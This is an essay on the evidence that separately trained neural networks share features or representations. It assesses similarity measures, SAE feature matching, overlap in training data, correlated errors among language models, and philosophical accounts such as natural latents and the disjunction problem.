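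Their own measurements show how much the result depends on which networks are compared. When they increased a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384, with ten neighbours throughout, the typical overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, a drop of about 91%. At the typical rates they report, the overlap would fall by about 58% for pairs of image networks and about 4% for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. The Pythia models therefore matched almost as well in fine detail as in broad categories. This supports the expectation that a feature will survive a change of seed, but it is much weaker support for convergence between networks of different kinds.

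### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian conclusion on other grounds. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If only one survives calibration, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they built a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that the two trees shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of image and language models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

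Next they required the distances to agree as well. If an input and its neighbour are a distance a apart in one network and b in the other, after adjusting for each network's overall scale, the shared link counts as

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

instead of 1. A small τ makes the test strict. If the distances differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, as 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when τ is 0.01. With τ at 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. Some fall was inevitable, since the formula can only lower the score. The better evidence is that stricter tests also flattened the rise with model size, for neighbours and trees alike. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations between inputs, both local and global, and much less on distances.

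The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because leaving out that link would make the tree longer. Shi and colleagues found that these links typically made up about 88% of the links two trees shared, so the tree is mostly another way of counting nearest neighbours. The number of remaining shared links, which join different clusters, exceeded chance in nearly every pair, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it rises with model size.

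### What training leaves open

Distances between inputs' activations may vary from one network to another because training often doesn't determine them. If we double a neuron's activation and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the output stays the same. The neuron's correlation with its counterpart in another network doesn't change either, but the distances do. More generally, stretching or rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the output as long as the next layer undoes it.

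Shi and colleagues studied this freedom in a network that compresses its inputs and rebuilds them using only multiplication and addition. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of training runs passed their tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the size of the training set, because the differences came from the random starting weights. With a small penalty, the runs agreed reliably on all three once they had about 4,000 examples. With or without the penalty, the runs agreed on the subspace they used.

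Larger networks didn't always match the theory's predictions. Shi and colleagues expected image classifiers trained without the penalty to disagree about neighbours, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. They also compared two training objectives that reward a network for placing altered copies of an image close together. They had proved, for a simplified case, that networks trained on the two objectives would rank all the distances in the same order. But when they trained real networks on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed even the test for neighbours. Agreement about neighbours is therefore common but not guaranteed, even between networks trained on the same images with similar objectives.

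### Features hidden in different mixtures

A measure can also miss agreement that exists. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) argues that superposition causes this when networks are compared by matching their neurons. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and another mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best correlation is 1/√n. With three features per neuron, two networks with identical features would score only 0.58.

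Longon and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that had to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. They combined even the features they shared into different mixtures, and most neurons had no counterpart with a similar mixture. When the researchers matched SAE features instead of neurons, the similarity score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks in each pair represented few of the same features. The researchers also report higher scores from matching SAE features in the deep layers of full-sized image classifiers trained with different seeds.

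So the low share of matching neurons in GPT-2 isn't strong evidence against shared features. But the researchers generated the artificial data from a list of 64 features they wrote, and training favored learning those features in both networks. Nobody has such a list for photographs or text, and it is still an open question whether networks trained on them would learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same network can share fewer than half of their features, and this instability also affects comparisons that match SAE features across networks. If SAEs trained on two different networks shared a hypothetical 35% of their features, the networks might still have nearly everything in common, and most of the mismatch could come from the SAEs. A cross-network score is hard to interpret without a score, measured the same way, for SAEs trained separately on one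 network.

Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason to expect both shared features and shared neighbours. They assume that each input has a small set of attributes and that a network represents the input roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. A heron and a duck share the attributes "bird" and "found near water", while a heron and a canoe share only the second. If one network gives "bird" twice the weight that another does, both will still place the heron nearer to the duck, but the distances will differ. When the directions interfere little and noise is low, the number of shared attributes largely determines which inputs are near each other. This would explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances do.

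The experiments by Bangachev and colleagues fit this account. SAE features extracted from different models often agreed better than the original activations did. Common English words also agreed better than rare ones, which is expected if models learn a word's attributes more accurately when they see it more often. But the experiments mostly compared similarities between inputs, calculated from all the SAE features together. They didn't match the features one by one, so the results support a shared arrangement of inputs more directly than a shared list of features.

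### An arrangement is not a list

The evidence that networks agree about which inputs are alike is therefore much better than the evidence that they share individual features. The agreement is strongest for broad categories and for networks trained in nearly the same way. The evidence for shared individual features consists of a small fraction of GPT-2's neurons, hand-checked cases such as curve detectors, and matched SAE features. Researchers haven't fully separated the instability of SAE features from real differences between networks.

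A realist can't infer that two networks have the same features just because their activations have similar geometry. Two maps of the same towns can agree on every distance even if one measures positions north and east and the other north-east and north-west, so the distances alone don't show which axes either map uses. Similarly, CKA and neighbour overlap don't change when we rotate a network's activations, so neither can identify one set of directions as the features. Two networks could score perfectly on both measures even if their later layers respond to entirely different directions.

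Shared features would explain why two networks give an input the same neighbours, so the match is some evidence for shared features, but weak evidence for any particular one. If an image network and a language model both place herons near ducks and far from lorries, each probably represents something that separates birds from vehicles. That might be one direction for "bird", or several for feathers, beaks and wings. If the networks differ on which pictures are closest to a heron among reeds, their agreement about birds does not support the existence of a feature for herons among reeds.

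The first premise of the convergence argument requires the same feature to recur, and researchers have to check that separately for each candidate. For a heron feature, they would have to find its counterpart in a second network, rule out near misses such as a detector of long legs, and check that removing the feature from each network affects its answers in the same way. A general similarity score for the two networks can help researchers decide where to look, but it can't replace any of those steps.

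## How far separately trained networks are independent

Suppose a researcher has found the same heron feature in two networks and has ruled out the near misses. The match's strength as evidence depends on what else the networks have in common. The table lists what they share in six kinds of comparison, from the most closely related pairs to the least.

| Comparison | What the two still share | Explanation it helps rule out |
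|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | examples, task, architecture | an accident of the starting weights |
| New examples from the same collection | the collection's habits, task, architecture | an accident of particular examples |
| Language models from different companies | much of the web, task, broad architecture | one company's choices |
| Different architectures | usually data and task | a quirk of one design |
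| Image network and language model | people's choice of subjects, often broad architecture | a quirk of photographs or of writing |
| Network and brain | a world that people have described and photographed | a quirk of artificial networks |

### New seeds and new examples

Retraining a network with a new random seed tests only whether a feature is an accident of one training run. Even this weak test isn't trivial to pass, since only 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons had consistent counterparts in copies trained with other seeds.

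In their 2025 experiments on the causes of similarity, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same amount of data, and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common from none to all. They used small image classifiers, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and small language models trained on Shakespeare or very simple stories. They compared each pair with CKA, which scores how similarly two networks arrange a set of inputs.

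The similarity scores rose steadily as the networks shared more training examples, with a few exceptions in the network that rebuilds images. The same happened when the researchers tested image classifiers on pictures unlike those in training, such as photographs of house numbers. So the networks are similar partly because they learned from the same examples.

For a realist, the important case is when the two networks have no training examples in common, because shared examples can't explain any similarity that remains. But both halves of the data still came from one collection. If we split the picture agency's photographs into two sets and train a network on each, both networks will learn to detect the logo. Comparing them can rule out the possibility that the logo detector depends on particular photographs, but not that it depends on the agency's habit of marking its photographs.

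Li and colleagues also varied the task. They made pictures that each contained a geometric shape and a digit, and gave every network the same pictures. In the least similar pairing, one network had to name the shape and the other the digit. In the most similar, both had to name the shape, the digit and the colour. CKA rose as the tasks came closer together, so networks can become more alike because of what people train them to do, even if the pictures stay the same. (The tasks also became harder, going from about ten categories to 800, and that may account for some of the rise.)

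To compare the causes, the researchers calculated the *mutual information* between overlap and CKA, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. It was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both varied together. These figures reflect how predictably similarity changes with overlap, not the size or direction of the change, so they can be high even if similarity falls as overlap rises. Similarity did fall for two of the image collections when networks shared more categories and the researchers tested them on familiar kinds of pictures. The ranking of the causes is therefore less certain than the finding that examples and tasks both matter.

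### Language models and the web

Large language models from different companies share some of their training data. Li and colleagues note that versions of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned partly from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 image and language networks. They call the networks "independently trained", but explain in an appendix that at this scale "complete independence of training data is unattainable". They use "independent" to mean that the networks had different architectures, objectives, training procedures and methods of selecting data.

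If Llama and Gemma share a feature, it is less likely to come from how one company filtered its text. But anything copied widely across the web will reach both models. Suppose an old bird guide said, wrongly, that herons nest only in reeds, and thousands of websites repeated it. Every company that gathered text from the web would collect many copies of this mistake, so agreement from another company's model would add almost no evidence about where herons nest.

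Image networks have a similar problem. Shang and colleagues report that the choice of dataset made little difference to how similar two image networks were when both had the same kind of training objective. This seems to conflict with the experiments on overlap, but those used small collections, in which particular examples probably matter more. A realist might say that accidental features average out in large datasets, leaving the structure of the visible world, while a sceptic might reply that these datasets contain many of the same photographs, taken by people with the same habits. Shang and colleagues accept that separating shared data from shared structure in the world is still an open question.

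### Different architectures

Olah and colleagues first showed curve detectors in four image networks. These networks have different designs, but all are *convolutional*, meaning that they apply the same small detectors all over an image, which favours local patterns like curves. Finding curve detectors in a fifth convolutional network would therefore be less informative than finding them in a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and learns how to combine information across them.

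*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* finds that architecture predicts similarity better than company or data source, but this is based on only four small models. In three of them, which came from different companies, each word can draw only on the words before it. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has a part that reads the whole text in both directions. In the middle layers, CKA similarity was between 0.16 and 0.42 for pairs of the first three models and at most 0.11 for pairs that included FLAN-T5.

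However, the groups overlapped when the comparison used nearest neighbours instead of CKA, with scores of 0.19 to 0.43 for pairs of the first three models and 0.10 to 0.40 for pairs with FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 was also the only model of the second kind, so anything else unusual about it, including the tasks it learned, could explain the gap. The evidence makes architecture a serious rival explanation, but doesn't show how much of the agreement it accounts for.

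Comparing untrained networks could show how much similarity comes from architecture alone, but the result seems to depend on the measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports higher similarity between untrained language models (a CKA of 0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Shang and colleagues used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. Neither comparison can rule out that an architecture makes training more likely to produce particular features.

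### Pictures, words and brains

A network trained only on images and one trained only on text share no training examples. A detector for a picture agency's logo, for example, would have no counterpart in a language model that was never trained on images of the logo. Comparing image networks with language models is therefore much more valuable than comparing networks trained from different seeds or chatbots from different companies.

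Shang and colleagues compared an image network with a language model using pairs of captioned photographs. For each pair, they drew an arrow from the first photograph to the second in the space of the image network's activations, and a corresponding arrow between the captions in the language model's space. They then rotated one space to fit the other as closely as possible and calculated the cosine of the angle between the arrows. They used 10,000 captioned photographs to find the rotation and different ones to test it.

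The average cosine between the vectors was 0.73 for two language models, 0.45 for two image networks, and 0.31 for a language model and an image network. The vectors had 500 dimensions, where random vectors usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so 0.31 is well above chance. But a cosine of 0.31 is an angle of about 72 degrees, so those vectors still point in quite different directions.

Some image networks learn from captions, which could bring them closer to language models, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with descriptions, scored 0.311 with the language model Llama 3, while DINO, which learns without captions, scored 0.306.

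People's choices still affect both kinds of data, as when a photographer and a nature writer both pick the heron in the reeds. The test also depends on what caption writers choose to mention. One might mention a dog and a ball but leave out the fence and the evening light. The language model receives only what the writer mentioned, so the test can find agreement only about things that people notice and write down.

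The researchers got a higher score, 0.49, when they averaged the activations for all the examples of a concept such as "dog" and drew arrows between concepts. They suggest that averaging removes details of pose, background and wording. But people defined these concepts and sorted the pictures into them, so averaging also preserves the criteria they used. Shang and colleagues reply that their networks had many different training objectives, so human labels in particular can't explain the convergence. This is a fair answer about labels, but it doesn't address how people chose what to photograph.

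Agreement between image and language networks is therefore evidence against explaining their similarity by quirks of photographs or prose, but not against explaining it by interests that photographers and writers share. A researcher could remove the photographers' influence by training the image network on footage from automatic cameras and checking whether it still agrees with language models, but no comparable source of text would remove the writers' influence.

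Brains are a more distant comparison, because they learn by different means and don't train on a company's dataset. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most of the studies fitted a formula that predicts a person's brain activity from a model's activations for the same material, and scored the model by how well the predictions correlated with the scans. Several found that larger models scored higher. But when one team compared trained models with untrained models of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, so it may have come largely from giving the formula more activations to predict from. A match with the brain does help rule out quirks of artificial networks as the explanation. But human brains produced the text that language models learn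 from, so a model may resemble a brain because it has learned to imitate what brains write. Vision should offer a cleaner test, because human brains didn't produce the shapes of natural objects such as shells, although people chose which ones to photograph.

### The same wrong answers

One way to estimate how much the things networks share matter is to look at their mistakes. Two models may give the same right answer because it is true, but when they give the same wrong answer, something else must explain the agreement.

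Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

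Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared architecture added about 8 points. These effects are small compared with the overall level of agreement, so most of the matching comes from something else.

Models from different companies can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related, but counting them as independent evidence would almost certainly be a mistake.

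More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. According to the researchers' regression, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies should give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. This suggests that the best models provide less independent evidence than weaker ones.

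In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

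This conclusion is too strong, because his definition of error builds in a correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, without any connection to each other or to the events. Their forecasts average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Whenever an event happens, both errors tend to be negative, and whenever it doesn't, both tend to be positive. The shared outcome has a variance of 0.25, and each forecaster's own choices add 0.0625, so the errors correlate at

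0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

This is roughly what Spiro found, although these two forecasters have nothing in common. To measure dependence, we would have to hold the outcome fixed, as with the newspaper and the radio station that report on the same game, by correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured people's errors in the same way, on similar events.

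Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave fifteen models 529 questions that called for numerical estimates and measured the errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 10,000 has an error of 2 if the true value is 100. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and the researchers averaged its errors.

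These average errors correlated at 0.83 between models, but questions with extremely large or small answers inflated the figure. When the researchers left those questions out, capped the largest errors or compared only ranks, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.67. All fifteen models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which creates a correlation by itself, much as Spiro's definition does. After the researchers removed the effect of this tendency, the more careful estimates were between 0.60 and 0.69, so the models had much in common beyond it.

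### What fifteen models are worth

A correlation of 0.65 may not sound disastrous, but it leaves very little for extra models to add. Suppose n models estimate a quantity and we average their answers. If each model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error of the average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. So n correlated models reduce the variance only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

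effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. For fifteen models with a correlation of 0.65, it gives

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.65) = 15 / 10.1 ≈ 1.5

Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.54 here. If the correlation were only 0.1, fifteen models would count as about six independent ones, and the limit would be ten.

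In the researchers' experiments, repeated answers from one model had errors that correlated at about 0.91, so thirty answers counted as only 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty of them typically reduced the error by 1.7%. Mixed teams of five models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than those of teams made up of copies of one model. But no mixture did better than the most accurate single model, so different models added some information, but not much.

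Even 1.5 may be too high. All fifteen models overestimated on average, and averaging across models can't remove an error that they all make in the same direction. The formula leaves out this shared error because a correlation measures only how errors vary from question to question.

The figure also depends on the questions. On a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, the correlation after removing the tendency towards middling numbers was 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the main set calculated the same way. A group of models therefore has no single effective number.

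### From mistakes to features

If this figure carried over to features, finding a feature in fifteen language models would provide about as much evidence as finding it in one and a half independent ones. It may not carry over from wrong answers to features, because two models can share a feature and use it differently, or reach the same wrong answer through different features.

*Convergence Without Understanding* gives some evidence, from 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems, that models can process a question in similar ways and still reach different answers. Pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar activations (a CKA of 0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Similarity was also much higher in the layers before a model's activations showed whether it would answer correctly (0.875) than in the layers after (0.274).

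The same study gives realists a reason for caution. Overall, the models' activations were more similar on the 201 problems that few models solved (CKA 0.897) than on the 224 that most solved (CKA 0.830), and a comparison of nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. If similar activations mainly reflected a shared grasp of reality, we might expect the reverse. Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on the easier problems, but in the other subjects similar activations were no sign that the models were right.

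Errors can also be correlated because of the test. Kim and colleagues compared the models' 60% agreement with random choice, which assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting. Suppose instead that one of them attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong answer

0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 54%

of the time. A test with one tempting wrong answer per question could therefore produce most of the agreement on Helm. It would help to know how often people choose the same wrong answers on the same questions. If they did so nearly as often as the models, the questions would be the likelier cause.

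Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, and they could make good models look especially dependent. Suppose a four-option test has 1,000 sound questions and 30 whose official answer is wrong. Two models err independently on the sound questions, and both give the true answer to the other 30, so they are marked wrong there with matching answers. If each model gets 40% of the sound questions wrong, both will miss 160 of them and match by chance on about 53. Adding the 30 faulty questions, they match on 83 of the 190 questions that both are marked wrong on, or 44%. If each gets only 10% of the sound questions wrong, both will miss 10 and match on about 3, which brings the total to 33 matches in 40, or 83%. The better models therefore look far more dependent, although their real mistakes are still independent.

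Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their own data for this problem. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in their key as possibly wrong. Leaving those questions out changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so a bad key is not the main explanation for their result. They can't say whether the rest comes from similar training text or from something about the questions.

If a question misleads every model in the same way, agreement among ten of them is no better evidence than one answer, whether the cause is the question's wording or the web text they learned from. But the cause matters a great deal if we want to apply the figure to features. If similar text is responsible, it could also give the models the same misleading features. If the questions are responsible, features unrelated to them might have far more independent support than we would infer from 1.5. Curve detectors, for instance,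 could be well supported even if every language model makes the same mistakes about herons.

Researchers could measure the dependence among features more directly by counting how often separately trained networks share features known to be misleading, like the logo detector. If networks from different companies often shared these features, their agreement about other features would deserve much less weight.

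## What the agreement could be evidence of

Suppose that researchers find a "dog" direction in many image networks, check that each network uses it, and rule out chance, a faulty tool and a picture agency's logo. The third premise of the convergence argument, attribution, links these findings to the conclusion that the feature is real. People who accept the same measurements disagree about this step. Some think the networks have found a kind of thing that exists in the world. Others attribute the agreement to pressures that the networks share, or to people's habits of recording the world. A third group doubts that similarity across networks shows what the direction is about, and instrumentalists treat the direction as a useful tool.

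### One reality behind the data

The boldest realist claim is that networks are converging on the same model of reality, which goes well beyond the finding that they increasingly agree about which inputs are alike. Huh and colleagues treat the world as a series of events that cameras, microphones and writers record in different ways. They define a model of reality as a model of how probable these events are and which occur together. Since pictures and texts record the same events, they argue, networks that learn from either should approach the same model.

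"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike as the networks grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. A larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also derive the result for an idealised world, using networks that learn which observations occur close together in time. After perfect training, the similarity between observations a and b equals, apart from a constant,

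log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a and b) is the probability that two neighbouring observations are a and b. Suppose dogs make up 10% of observations, leads 5%, and a dog followed by a lead 2% of neighbouring pairs. The ratio is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 4, and its logarithm is about 1.4. For unrelated things the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. If writers had exactly one word for every event a camera can record, and never left an event out, "dog" and "lead" would occur in text with the same probabilities, and a language network would learn the same similarity of 1.4.

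Real writers leave things out, and if they seldom mentioned the lead when they mentioned the dog, the pair might make up only 0.5% of the text. The ratio would fall to 1, and the language network would represent dogs and leads as unrelated. Huh and colleagues accept that their derivation doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that networks will agree only to the extent that their data carry the same information. In a preliminary test, image and language networks agreed more closely when the captions were more detailed.

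The derivation wouldn't give us a "dog" direction even in the idealised world, because rotating a network's activations leaves all the similarities unchanged. We also learn little from it about what the events are. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be an index that links observations, with no further physical meaning. Two networks could then share a perfect model of which observations go together, and it would still be an open question whether dogs are a kind of thing in nature. But Huh and colleagues also relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that science is converging on the truth, which suggests something stronger.

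An example from "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" shows how hard it is to get from the weaker claim to the stronger. The paper estimates how similar colours are from which colours occur together in photographs, and separately from language models. Both arrangements roughly match the way people perceive colours, which is impressive for the language models because text contains no colours. However, which colours look alike to people depends partly on human eyes, and ordinary colour cameras imitate human eyes. The match is good evidence for something beyond the quirks of text or photographs, but that something could be human vision.

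### Natural latents

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) offers a different account of why minds might share concepts. A dog consists of an enormous number of molecules, but somebody at the other end of the street needs to know little more than that there is a dog, where it is and which way it is running. Wentworth hypothesizes that the physical world is full of things like this, whose effects far away depend on a short summary of their details. He suggests that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learning system will find them.

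Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain its observations. For example, suppose a folder contains photographs of many different dogs or of many different cats, and we draw two of them, X₁ and X₂. The species, which we can call Λ, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

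- **Mediation.** Once we know the species, one photograph tells us nothing more about the other: P(X₁ and X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either photograph is enough, without the other, to tell us the species.

Mediation is the same idea as screening off. It would fail if all the dog pictures came from one breeder of spaniels, because seeing a spaniel in the first photograph would make us expect another even if we knew the folder contained dogs. The weather in the first photograph would fail redundancy, because we couldn't work it out from the second. In Wentworth and Lorell's main example, the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium, and the natural latent is the temperature. We can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once we know it, we learn nothing about one chunk from the details of the other.

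Suppose two modellers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the photographs but explain them with different latents, both of which meet the first condition. The theorem is that Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose Alice's latent is the species, and Bob's leaves equal chances that the folder holds dogs or cats. The photographs are independent given Bob's latent, so half the time one would show a dog and the other a cat. This never happens, because every folder contains a single species, so Bob's latent must determine the species. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent follows from any latent that makes the photographs independent. Bob could use the first photograph itself as his latent, because once we have it, the second adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then follow from the first photograph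 alone, and by the same reasoning from the second alone, so it is redundant.

The result also holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. If a photograph leaves a 1% doubt about the species, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

This improves on saying that good concepts carve nature at its joints, but it falls short of realism about the dog direction in three ways. First, Bob's latent has to contain the information about species, but it doesn't need a separate "dog" variable. He might keep track only of breeds, from which anyone could work out the species. A network could also carry the information without having a direction for it or using it in later layers.

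Second, the theorem assumes that the models already make the same predictions about the same observations. If every dog picture carried a logo and no cat picture did, the presence of the logo would meet both conditions as well as the species does. Any two natural latents determine each other, so the theorem would treat the logo and the species as equivalent. Naturalness is therefore a property of the set of photographs, and it extends to the animals only if the photographs are a fair sample.

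Third, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. The claim that natural latents usually exist in the real world is a separate hypothesis that needs evidence. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of Wentworth's programme, also separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions.

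Even with temperature, the most favourable case, an observer has to choose the chunks. You can tell the temperature from either of two large volumes of gas, but not from a single molecule. The gas determines whether chunks of a given size meet the conditions, so it seems too quick to conclude that the abstraction comes from the observer's choice of scale. Similarly, it takes an observer of roughly our size to care about dogs, but such an observer can't make two photographs of different dogs have more in common than they do.

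### Shared pressures

A more modest explanation is that networks develop a dog direction for much the same reason that whales and fish developed similar shapes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on why minds come to share concepts, draws this comparison between evolution and learning. Systems under similar pressures in similar surroundings will form similar abstractions, and this can be true even if the abstractions don't mark divisions in the world itself.

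The most widespread pressure is to save effort. It takes about 10²⁵ numbers to describe an apple atom by atom, but its position and movement are often all that matter. Any system with limited resources gains by treating the apple as one object. Other pressures are much more local. The essay's examples include living at the scale of metres and seconds, having eyes instead of sonar, and learning from data that people produced.

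Biologists also ask what a convergent feature depends on. A shark's shape depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The essay gives a parallel from image classifiers. They label ordinary photographs as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers when given each image at several resolutions at once. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline to make it a mountain, or colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur.

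Two networks' "dog" directions could agree on every photograph in a test set and still disagree on altered ones. The agreement would be real, but it would depend on the kind of picture. A researcher could easily check for this by altering pictures until one network's dog direction responds strongly, then seeing whether the other network's does too.

In a reply published with the essay, a defender of natural abstractions complained that the essay doesn't clearly explain how features of the world differ from features that many learners come to share under pressure. If the only pressures needed are to predict well and to use few resources, every learner faces them, and the two ideas nearly coincide. The dispute is then about how many extra pressures a learner must face to form a given concept. It may need very few to form "solid object", but to form "dog" it may also have to live among dogs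 or have some reason to tell them from foxes.

### The world as people record it

Some sceptics accept that networks converge but think they converge on the world at human scale, as human instruments record it. Cameras capture roughly the light that people can see, and photographers and writers pick subjects that interest people. So if dogs matter to people, many kinds of networks will learn a dog feature. On this view, adding satellite images, medical scans and data from particle detectors would make the data more varied but wouldn't remove the human influence, since people designed those instruments and decided where to point them.

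This view also implies that networks trained on very different material, such as simulations of galaxies or molecules, might form concepts that don't translate into ours. Physicists use different concepts at different scales. Someone designing spectacles can treat light as rays, but the colours of a soap film make sense only if light is a wave.

The argument is strong against the idea that all networks are converging on one final representation, but weaker against realism about dogs. A dog is about a metre long, so we should expect instruments built for galaxies to miss it. Being detectable only at one scale doesn't make something a human invention. The sceptic has a better case with categories that depend on what people want, such as "pet" or "weed". A network might have equally clear directions for "dog" and "pet", and recurrence across networks wouldn't show that one is a biological kind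 and the other depends on an animal's relationship with people.

### What the direction is about

All these explanations assume that the direction represents dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similarity between networks can't establish this, because of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose the direction is active for 1,000 pictures, of which 970 show dogs and 30 show horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and be wrong 30 times, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be wrong. The pattern of activity fits both descriptions. Finding more networks that respond to exactly the same pictures doesn't help decide between them, because those networks' activity fits both descriptions too.

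Many philosophers solve the problem by looking at what a state is for. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state in an animal's brain represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because it helped the animal's ancestors act successfully. A state that helped them deal with dogs represents dogs, and its response to a dimly lit horse is a mistake. Networks have no such ancestors, but Nicholas Shea allows functions to come also from learning and feedback. An image classifier that was penalized in training for labelling horses as dogs has the kind of history that can give its states functions.

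Landau and Keren therefore recommend finding out how later parts of a network use a representation and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. This is good advice, but it may not always give one answer. Training kept the logo detector because it helped the network answer "horse", so we could say its job is to indicate horses and it does that badly. We could also say its job is to indicate the logo, which later layers use as a sign of a horse. And if a network was trained only to fill in missing patches of pictures, its training never treated calling a horse a dog as a mistake.

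They also cite the finding by Gröger and colleagues that network size inflates some similarity scores, and take it as a sign that the philosophical worry has practical consequences. The finding is only loosely connected to that worry. Correcting the scores removes agreement that would arise by chance, but two networks with perfect corrected scores could still both represent "dog, or horse in poor light".

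Huh and colleagues could answer that they never needed each direction to have a definite meaning. Landau and Keren accept that the Platonic hypothesis has a weaker reading, on which networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. They object to the further step from a shared model to the structure of reality. But the weaker reading doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a particular feature is real, because they first need to know what the feature means, and the weaker reading doesn't specify that.

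### Features as tools

Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether we should expect everything a network represents to have its own direction, with a single meaning that people can understand. If it did, a complete list of features would be a complete description of the network. Smith doubts that concepts come in such units. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds. Some directions may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could explain the counter from the program's input.

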